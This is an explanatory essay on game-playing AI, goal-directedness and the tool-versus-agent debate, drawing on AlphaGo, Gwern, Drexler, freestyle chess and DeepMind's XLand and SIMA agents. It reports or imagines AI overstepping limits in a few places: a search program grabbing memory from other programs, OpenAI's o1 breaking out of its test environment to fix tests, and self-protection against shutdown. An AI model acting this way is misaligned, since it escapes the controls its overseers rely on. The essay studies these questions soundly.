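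*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that an agent learned to wander about, or "pace," before committing to a plan. Its network does some computation at every step, so pacing gives it more time to work out the plan. The agent learned to gain a useful resource, time, even though its objective covered only the current puzzle.

Gwern has suggested how a program like AlphaZero might gain resources at the expense of other programs, even with no action for doing so:

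1. The search tree grows until it fills the computer's memory, because the developers set no limit or set it wrongly.
2. The operating system shuts down some program to free memory, and that program happens to be a different one.
3. The search uses the freed memory to examine more positions, so it judges them better and wins more often.
4. Training then reinforces whatever made the tree grow so fast early in the game.

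The program would have no representation of other programs. Gwern's account is speculative, and he notes that the benefit might be indistinguishable from noise to AlphaZero's network. A network that directly controlled how the tree grew would be more likely to learn the trick. A critic replied that the scenario depends on the details of one computer and that a simple memory cap would prevent it. The cap would work, but only if someone thought to add it. The example illustrates that a program can have effects beyond the legal moves it makes.

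### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

An objective that covers one episode does not guarantee a system that behaves as if only one episode mattered. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test of this. A learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

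| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. With the discount factor set to zero, only the current reward counted, so each step was like a separate one-move game. A learner with that objective should defect every time, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

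They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, learners often cooperated. A learner that has been cooperating collects 0 per step, while a constant defector collects −0.5, so the copying favours cooperators even though each learner's own objective favours defection. Q-learning, a different learning method, ended up cooperating most of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop, because its estimates mixed the benefits of its previous choice with those of its current one.

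Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner received the benefit of each cooperative choice. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had made the system change its users' interests faster.

AlphaGo Zero also had an outer loop, in which a new version had to beat the current best before replacing it. But every game started from an empty board, so no move could make a later game easier, and the selection had no such moves to favour. Suppose instead that developers entered a program in a Diplomacy league with public names, training each version on single games but keeping the versions that scored best over a season. They might end up with programs that keep their promises, because players would trust those programs in later games.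 Whether a system's incentives stop at the end of a game therefore depends on how its developers choose between versions, as well as on the reward they wrote.

### Four separate tests

"Does it have a goal?" combines several questions that have different answers for the same program. Four tests keep them apart:

| Test | What would count as passing | Game programs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Steering within the game | Reaching a winning position against many different replies | The strong ones pass, with gaps such as KataGo's rings |
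| Steering outside the game | Using an available action that is not a move in the game to help it win | AlphaGo had no such action; Cicero influenced real people, but through messages that were part of the game |
| Carrying aims between games | Giving something up in one game to gain more in a later one | AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Cicero began each game afresh |
| Protecting itself | Acting to avoid being switched off, replaced or retrained | No sign of it, and these programs had no information about such events |

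A system can fail a test for a goal because it lacks the ability to pass. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about a language model finding its way around a grid, and tests the model's basic skills first. The same caution applies to AlphaGo, which never had the chance to pass the second test. If its training had included a button that removed the opponent's stones, AlphaGo would surely have learned to press it.

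The third test is whether a system has a persistent goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of purpose on which a system reaches level 2 if it maintains its goals "within a single context or short horizon". The game programs reach level 2 at most. A language model that revises its programs between the rounds of a tournament and leaves itself notes can pass the third test without showing any sign that it would pass the fourth.

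The fourth test is easy to misread. OpenAI Five's heroes ran from danger because OpenAI had set a penalty for dying, but a hero is a piece in the game, and losing one didn't harm the program. Self-protection also doesn't require a persistent goal. If a program could detect and prevent an attempt to switch it off mid-game, it would have a reason to do so, because staying on would help it win. That reason would disappear when the game ended.

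## Does AlphaGo show that agents will outcompete tools?

A chess program that shows a player the move it rates highest does much the same calculation as one that plays the move. Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped to keep it as an adviser, leaving every action to a person. Others expect advisers to lose to systems that act on their own, and they cite AlphaGo as an example.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

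Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of *tool AI* in 2012, in a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument. In his account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver is free to take another.

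Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and he listed the chess program Rybka among his examples. He also answered the objection that a powerful system must act to gather data. A tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, or it could take a few simple actions that people had approved in advance. As people gained experience with the tool, they could drop particular checks. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to gain power quickly, but thought the remedy was security measures against such people.

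### Gwern's reply

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents on both economics and intelligence.

The economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay. Speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. If the program becomes 100 times as fast, the process becomes only 1.98 times as fast, and the overseer causes 99% of the remaining delay. Removing the overseer at that point would speed up the process by another factor of 101. A firm might accept somewhat worse decisions in return for the extra speed.

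Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to locate an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and can check whether any given number is above or below it. Locating the cut-off to within 0.001 would take roughly 1,000 numbers chosen at random, but only 10 if the learner always checked the middle of the remaining range, because each check halves the range and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choosing which examples to train on, how long to think about a problem and how to design the network.

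Exploring also provides data that human games lack. In Go, a player can copy each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Gwern says a network trained only on human games may respond badly to this, because the people in those games didn't play that way.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except give answers, so it can do anything a tool can. If $T$ is the set of policies open to a tool, $A$ is the set open to an agent, and $V(\pi)$ measures how well a policy does, then $T$ is part of $A$ and

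$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi).$$

He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses.

The inequality compares the best possible policies, but training may find a much worse policy. Also, if $V$ leaves out the harm that an unapproved action could do, the agent may score higher and still be the worse choice.

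Only the condition about the horizon could require a persistent goal, if the agent has to explore against real opponents. AlphaGo explored in practice games instead.

### DeepMind's own comparisons

Gwern calls AlphaGo's training on human games "only a prelude" to the self-play that took it from professional to superhuman strength. DeepMind's measurements confirm that self-play mattered, but they differ from Gwern's account of how much each factor contributed.

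Self-play made the policy network much stronger than the imitation network it started from. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Silver and colleagues report that the best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

AlphaGo's search still worked better with move suggestions from the imitation network than from the self-play network. Self-play therefore helped mainly through the value network, which did better when trained on the self-play network's games than on the imitation network's.

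DeepMind also rated versions of its programs with parts removed. The last two ratings come from a later tournament, so they are only roughly comparable to the first three.

| Program | Learned from | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitation network alone | Human games | No | 1,517 |
| The same network with search, but no value network | Human games | Yes | 2,416 |
| Full AlphaGo on one machine | Human games and self-play | Yes | 2,890 |
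| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Yes | 5,185 |

Search added 899 rating points to a program that had learned only from people. The value network, the only part that depended on self-play, added another 474, which corresponds to winning about 94% of games against the version without it. Fan Hui, a professional, was rated 2,908, so imitation had not produced a professional-level player even with search. Gwern's summary therefore overstates how strong AlphaGo was before self-play and leaves out what search contributed.

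Search doesn't clearly support either side. Gwern counts a program's choice of what to compute as a kind of agency. In Karnofsky's view, searching for the best move is part of the calculation, and a tool can do any amount of it.

In the fairest test of self-play, Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a second network of the same design, trained to predict the moves in human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Since the networks had the same design, the difference must have come from their training.

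Even this test does not isolate the benefit of choosing what to learn from, because some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage probably came from having more data, and more informative data. It played 4.9 million games in three days, while the human collection contained about 160,000. It also learned from the probabilities its search assigned to all the moves in a position, whereas the human record gave only the move somebody had played.

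DeepMind also made many of the choices about what the programs learned from. To train the original value network, it had the imitation network play up to a randomly chosen point in each game. The program then made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. Only the position just after the random move went into the training data. The developers, not the program, decided that the network should see unusual positions.

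Exploration can also leave gaps of its own, as self-play did with KataGo's misjudged rings of stones.

### Three kinds of autonomy

The debate over tools and agents conflates three kinds of autonomy: exploring during training, acting without approval, and choosing goals. A system can have any of these without the others.

AlphaGo is good evidence for letting a system explore during training. AlphaGo Zero played some 735 million moves in its first three days of self-play, assuming about 150 moves per game. A person approving one move every second would have needed 23 years. Karnofsky's proposal can allow for this, because people could approve moves in a simulated game as a class, knowing that none of them affects anything outside it. The trained system could still be a tool. DeepMind could have had AlphaGo display its preferred move and its estimate of who was winning, and left the decision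 to a person.

AlphaGo provides almost no evidence about *acting without approval*. In Seoul, a DeepMind researcher, Aja Huang, placed its stones on the board. Each side had two hours of thinking time, so someone could also have reviewed its moves. AlphaGo might have played worse if a weaker human could overrule it, but the match did not test this. Gwern's evidence comes from elsewhere, including trading and teams that combine humans with chess programs.

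The video games support his economic argument better. OpenAI Five acted several times a second, so a version that waited for a person to approve each action could hardly have played. People could have approved a general plan beforehand, but the program would have had to carry it out alone.

None of these systems chose its own aims, and Gwern's two main arguments do not require a system to do so. The trading firm that removes the program's overseer still decides what the program should maximise. *Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool might gain wider powers by proposing a plan that turns it into an agent, but AlphaGo could only propose moves in Go.

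AlphaGo is evidence that agents will outcompete tools that learn only from records of what people have done. Gwern defines a tool in roughly this way, as a system limited to learning from existing data and barred from acting. The evidence does not apply to Karnofsky's kind of tool, which he defines by what happens after the calculation.

### Learning without acting

Drexler responds to the argument about intelligence by pointing out that learning and performing are separable. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves difficult problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. A released system can stay fixed while a separate process learns from the pooled experience of many copies and produces the next version. As with AlphaGo, the released system can then benefit from exploration without doing any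 itself.

He partly accepts the argument about speed, because those who refuse to give AI control could lose in high-frequency trading and battlefield tactics. For long-term strategy, he argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest several excellent options, and a person under pressure could quickly choose one. This is consistent with Gwern's arithmetic, because human approval adds little to the total delay when a plan takes months to prepare and an hour to approve.

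A network can even learn from another system's exploration without playing any games itself. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs to predict moves and results from a fixed set of games that AlphaGo Zero had already played. When all four used the same search, the best design was about 1,200 Elo points stronger than the one from the earlier AlphaGo.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related argument about language models. He agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them. But he thinks that prediction on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, and that a small amount of further training can then adapt the model to a role. For example, he estimates that 99.9% of the training computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, went into predicting the next piece of text.

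The original AlphaGo had a less extreme version of the same split. DeepMind spent about three weeks training the imitation network on 50 graphics processors, then one day improving it through self-play on the same number. Training the value network to predict the results of recorded games took another week, not counting the work of generating those games. AlphaGo Zero later showed that learning to predict from human data gave a faster start in Go but was not needed to reach the highest level.

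Language models may not develop the way AlphaGo did. The rules of Go give every finished game a definite result, so a program can practise without people to judge it. Most writing and advice can't be tested this way, although computers can check many answers in mathematics and programming.

### What language-model agents change

Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and thought its general picture had held up well, even though language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one language model could translate, summarise and write code. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to create systems for narrow roles. The models had also acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action, which made him less worried that extensive reinforcement learning would be needed.

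He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and he expected people to develop them even though he saw little extra value in them.

Since then, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train language models, especially on problems with checkable answers. In 2025 and 2026 they turned these models into widely used agents that write and run programs, search for information and carry out long sequences of steps. This is strong evidence for Gwern's economic prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that laboratories are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

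The evidence on intelligence is more divided. Reinforcement learning has improved the models' reasoning, as Gwern would expect, and Barak's 99.9% is no longer a good guide to how developers allocate computing power. But nearly all of these agents start from a model that learned by predicting text, so they resemble the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. Gwern disputes that such prediction is free of agency. He writes that GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only to predict text, and that this made him take more seriously the worry that a tool could behave like an agent.

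Drexler's separation of learning from performing also still partly holds. Developers usually release a model as a fixed version, and users give it tasks that end. But the same model can take on very different tasks, and it often chooses many intermediate steps without approval. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model had found an unexpected way to pursue a goal that people had given it. Requiring a person to approve each command might have prevented this, but it would also have slowed down ordinary commands.

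## Does human direction still add anything against strong machines?

Waiting for a person to approve each action slows a system down, but the delay could be worthwhile if the person improves its decisions. Chess players have tested this since 1998 by using *engines* (chess programs) during their games. Usually the engine suggests moves and a person makes the final choice, which is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool.

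### From advanced chess to freestyle

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue the year before, played six games against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in León, Spain. Each man had an engine beside him, a format Kasparov called *advanced chess*. They tied 3–3. The match could not measure what the people added, because both had the same help and no engine played alone.

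*Freestyle* tournaments, a series of online chess events held from 2005 to 2008, compared people using computers with engines playing alone. Anyone could enter with any kind of help, and some entrants just let an engine play. Four days before the first event ended, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. But two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event. Their ratings were about 1,685 and 1,400, roughly 1,000 points below those of some grandmasters in the field. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human colleague and computers of his own.

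The winners described their method a few days later in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or from the engines' suggestions. Each analysed different lines, and they then compared the promising ones across several engines. They had also learned which kinds of position each engine misjudged. In the game that decided the final, they used an opening Stephen had tried in hundreds of online engine games. Later in that game they rejected the move almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another would make Dobrov misplace his queen.

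In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) credited their win to their skill at "coaching" their computers. He drew the general lesson that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat stronger players and stronger machines (passage reprinted in Los Thunderlads, *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*). Their later results were good but less remarkable. By mid-2007 they had played 65 rated freestyle games, scored 58% and stood 33rd on the freestyle rating list. A better process probably helped them, but less than their one tournament win suggested.

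### When people stopped helping

Gwern, who argues more broadly that tools lose to agents, recalls the human share of the work shrinking in stages. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from the engines' suggestions. Around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare openings. Gwern gives no results to support that date, and the tournament records suggest a slower and less tidy change.

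In June 2007, an engine called Mission Control finished first of 112 in the qualifying tournament for the sixth freestyle event. It ran on 32 processors, and nobody chose its moves. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the participants let their engines play automatically, and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines playing alone. On those figures, having a person choose the moves made no difference to the chance of qualifying.

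In the final, however, human–engine teams took the top places and Mission Control came sixth, with 4 points from 9 games. In its first game an opponent sacrificed a rook, and to detect the danger the engine had to find a queen sacrifice several moves later. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, explains that that sacrifice was still beyond the engine's *horizon*, the depth to which it could search, when it made its critical choices. The human team had found the idea by exploring the position with an engine. But nine games are few, and the player who came fourth chose moves himself in only two of his games and left the rest to his engine.

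*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a much larger sample, comparing 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. A stronger engine from 2013 served as the judge. Freestyle entrants supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judge's preferred move, whereas two equally good groups should each have supplied about half. They did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the average size of their errors, but the engines that did best on that measure had played at slower time limits, so the comparison is a little unfair to the freestyle entrants. Some of the freestyle entrants were themselves engines playing without people, which makes it harder to tell how much the people contributed.

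A human-led team won the 2014 Freestyle Battle against a field that included specialists in pure computer chess. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers scored 20.5 points from 29 games in a field of 30, one point more than the runner-up. In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human–engine team came third. Human direction therefore seems to have kept some value for several years after Gwern's turning point, though the result of a single tournament isn't enough to establish when that value ended.

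Gwern's claim about the mistakes is better supported. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games, apparently from the 2014 event, that went wrong for reasons unrelated to chess skill. Several players entered the wrong move. One player, short of time, assumed he had blundered and resigned in a position that was only slightly worse.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Haste and wrong clicks should matter much less there, so it is a better test of whether people can still add anything.

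Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. In the 2007 freestyle final, 62% of games were drawn. Jon Edwards won the 32nd correspondence chess world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Decades earlier, Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

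Until a few years before that title, Edwards could still win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, a respected opening book recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead, and engines of the time rated it favourably. But the two players' bishops would have been on opposite-coloured squares, which lets the defender block the pawns and draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. The engines could not search far enough to establish that one ending was drawn and the other winning.

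Edwards tried something similar against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final, after neural-network engines had arrived. He planned to manoeuvre behind a fixed wall of pawns until Osipov had to advance one of his own too far. It took 37 moves to force the pawn halfway. Edwards believed he could force it further, but he would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player may claim a draw after 50. He changed plans and the game was drawn. Edwards thinks this kind of slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

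So many draws might mean that people no longer add anything, but they would also hide any contribution people did make. The first world champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, thought that a properly played game should end in a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. As players make fewer mistakes, the better player can win fewer games.

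Suppose a team loses only when it makes a decisive mistake, and two equal teams each do so in 2% of their games. One team then finds a better analyst, who halves its rate to 1%. It now wins 2% of its games, loses 1% and draws the rest, for an average score of 50.5%. That advantage would take about 1,200 games to reach two standard errors. If the two rates had been 20% and 10%, the improved team would have scored 55%, and about 120 games would have been enough. Halving mistakes is a large improvement in both cases, but in the first it would barely show in a tournament's results.

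Correspondence chess also has no engines competing on their own, so even a decisive game does not show whether the winner's ideas or hardware made the difference. Players have looked for ways to make draws more informative. The ICCF considered a new tiebreak rule in 2023, and in November 2025 readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* were arguing about a "favored draw" for a player who finishes with more material. Such a rule might let small advantages affect the results again, but it would also change what players are trying to achieve.

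### When a weaker partner helps

Outside chess, researchers have compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two on the same tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in average performance in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

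| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
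| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone than they did together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Giving them the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Some arithmetic helps to explain the last two rows. Let $A$ be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and $H$ the share in which only the person is right. When exactly one of them is right, the person picks the correct answer with probability $s$. If the pair simply fails when both are wrong, it beats the AI alone only if

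$$s > \frac{A}{A+H}.$$

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. If their mistakes were independent, people chose correctly in only about 60% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, and they needed 69% to improve on the AI alone. In another part of the same study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. By the same calculation, people chose correctly in about 86% of the disagreements, and they needed only 61% to improve on people working alone.

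The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the machine improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the person 55%, the person would have to settle 98.8% of the cases where they disagreed correctly. A chess player who overrules a modern engine is in roughly this position. Cramton and Stephen had an easier task in 2005, because their engines made more mistakes and they had studied those mistakes.

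A weak partner can still help if it intervenes only where the strong one is known to fail. A novice who had learned to recognise the rings that KataGo misjudges, and overruled it only then, would probably make it harder to beat with that attack without changing the rest of its play. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing tasks in this way, but only three of their experiments assigned separate parts to people and AI in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to show whether the division helps. Their experiments end in mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is probably now better alone more often.

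### Choosing moves and choosing aims

Drexler accepts machine control of fast tactical decisions but expects high-level strategy to be different, because the stakes are higher, the decisions are less urgent, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. A strategy developed slowly can still include fast responses. For example, officials have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for immediate retaliation.

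Drexler proposes AI advisers that would list options for leaders and compare their costs, benefits and risks separately, without assuming a single formula for what people want. Suppose one plan has a 70% chance of holding a territory and would lead to about 1,000 deaths, while another has a 65% chance and would lead to about 100. Neither is better on every count, so both would stay on the list and people would choose between them. Leaders could also approve a flexible strategy in advance for fast-moving events. Drexler thinks that handing more and more of these decisions to AI would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

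Correspondence chess counts against part of this argument. Its players have plenty of time, yet their choices among moves still lost most of their value, so removing time pressure does not by itself preserve a useful role for human judgement. But Drexler only needs people's choices to do little harm, even if they are no better than the machine's. If an engine lists three moves that all hold the draw, a person can pick any of them and lose nothing. People do harm when they reject the whole list or choose badly in a hurry, as the player who resigned too early did.

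Competition could also pressure leaders to accept whichever plan was most likely to win. If a country faced ten such disputes and always chose the plan that saved lives, it would be less than half as likely to hold all ten territories as a rival that always chose the plan with the better odds. Approving a flexible strategy in advance could also weaken leaders' control, because the machine would in practice decide whatever the strategy left open.

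Chess can't show whether people should keep choosing the aims, because its rules fix the aim. Every move leads towards a win, a draw or a loss, so an engine can rank all the options on one scale. In the 2005 final, Cramton and Stephen did look beyond the single game, changing their opening in game three because they had found no good answer to Dobrov's moves in game one. But the tournament had already set their goal. A leader choosing between the two plans for the territory has to decide how many lives the territory is worth, and would still have to decide that with a more accurate forecast of each plan's results.

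## Can one system play many games, and does breadth bring goals that last?

AlphaGo's developers built its aim into its training, and the aim never changed. A system that plays many games has to be told which aim applies each time. Developers usually do this with *goal-conditioned* training, in which a description of the goal, $g$, is part of what the system observes. Training looks for a policy with a high value of

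$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_g(s_1) + \dots + r_g(s_T)\,\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$ and $r_g$ is the reward under goal $g$. The outer average runs over goals, with a new one for each episode.

One network can therefore pursue opposite goals. Suppose half the episodes reward holding a purple ball and the other half reward keeping away from it. A system that still pursued the last episode's goal would often lose reward, so training discourages this. When the episode ends, the description of its goal disappears and only the ability to pursue the next one remains. But training also favours behaviour that helps with nearly every goal, such as looking around before acting, and this can become a fixed habit.

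### XLand

DeepMind tried this on a large scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and simple objects. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built goals out of statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as that a purple sphere is near a black pyramid. A goal can offer several options, each with several parts. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when part $j$ of option $i$ is true and 0 otherwise, the reward is

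$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and the player earns a point for each step in which every part of at least one option is true. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen. Players know only their own goals.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task, the training system ran it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that moved at random. It kept the task only if:

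- the agent rarely got a high score,
- the agent reliably did better than the random player, and
- the random player did not do well.

Under one example set of settings, the agent would have to beat the random player by at least 2 points in all ten runs and never score more than 450. An outer loop of population-based training adjusted these settings. Removing the filter lowered the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%.

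The final agent scored on every test task that a person could do, including games it had never trained on. That is a low bar, because one point out of 900 counted as scoring. Its behaviour was more impressive in a world with no ramp to the upper floor, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

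The agent failed in other new situations. It fell into a chasm and stayed there, having never trained in a world with places it could not escape. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps, or to lead another player onto a particular floor, even though that player was following it. On a selection of hand-written tasks, it scored 39% of a generous upper limit. Thirty minutes of extra training on each task raised this to 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached about 9%.

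Stooke and colleagues also tested whether an old goal still affects the agent after it gets a new one. In 500 simple tasks, they gave the agent one goal for the first third of a longer episode and then replaced it with another. The agent did almost exactly as well as when they wiped its memory at the switch. This is good evidence that the agent dropped the first goal, though the experiment didn't test competition because the other players stood still.

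Some of the agent's habits stayed the same whatever its goal. Broad training had made it tend to seek out the other player to see what they were doing, which is useful for many goals. But each time, it did this to serve the goal of the current two-minute game.

### AdA and repeated trials

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could use what it learned in one attempt at a task in the next. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a new version of XLand with rules that can be hidden from the player. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA had to discover hidden rules by experimenting.

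AdA attempted each task in a series of trials lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each trial, but AdA kept its memory until the last one ended. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so everything it learned about a new task was in that memory.

Experimenting is useful to AdA when it has several trials, because a poor result in one can lead to better results in the next. It tried different combinations of objects in early trials, then repeated the successful ones more efficiently. This is close to keeping a goal between games, but it lasts only while AdA repeats the same task with the same goal.

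Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA and human players improved at a similar rate, although lag may have lowered the people's scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because those tasks required difficult control.

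### SIMA and SIMA 2

XLand's goals used an artificial language in a world built for research. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows instructions in ordinary English and plays commercial video games. SIMA learned by imitating people playing games such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. It sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Most of its tasks, such as mining a mineral or opening a menu, take less than about ten seconds.

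SIMA scores each action with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. If turning left scores 1 without the instruction and 2 with it, setting the strength of the exaggeration to 1 raises the final score to 3. This makes SIMA follow its instructions more closely.

In No Man's Sky, SIMA completed 34% of a set of tasks, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for a version that received no instructions. Training on many games helped SIMA, which on average did 67% better than agents that had each trained on a single game. Versions trained on every game but one could also use general skills, such as walking downhill or picking out an object by its colour, in the game they had not trained on. In some tests, Abi Raad and colleagues interrupted one instruction with another to check that SIMA switched, so an agent that kept pursuing its earlier goal would have failed.

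In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) built SIMA's successor from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model. They trained it on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA in these environments and came close to experienced players, though it was still weak at combat.

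SIMA 2 faced a harder test in two games it had never trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. It beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in both, and completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with SIMA's two. People playing for the first time succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. Bolton and colleagues think SIMA 2 is approaching that level. However, they counted only people's first attempts because people learned the games within two or three tasks, so the comparison leaves out the large advantage people have in learning quickly.

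SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. The model that sets the tasks can assign more practice in SIMA 2's weaker skills.

SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played for hours. Gemini's scores were both the training signal and the final measure, so some of the gain may reflect quirks of the scoring. A version that practised on tasks Gemini set provides better evidence of improvement. With people giving it instructions, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

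In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an AI and games researcher at NYU, calls SIMA 2 an interesting result. He says that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded, and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode".

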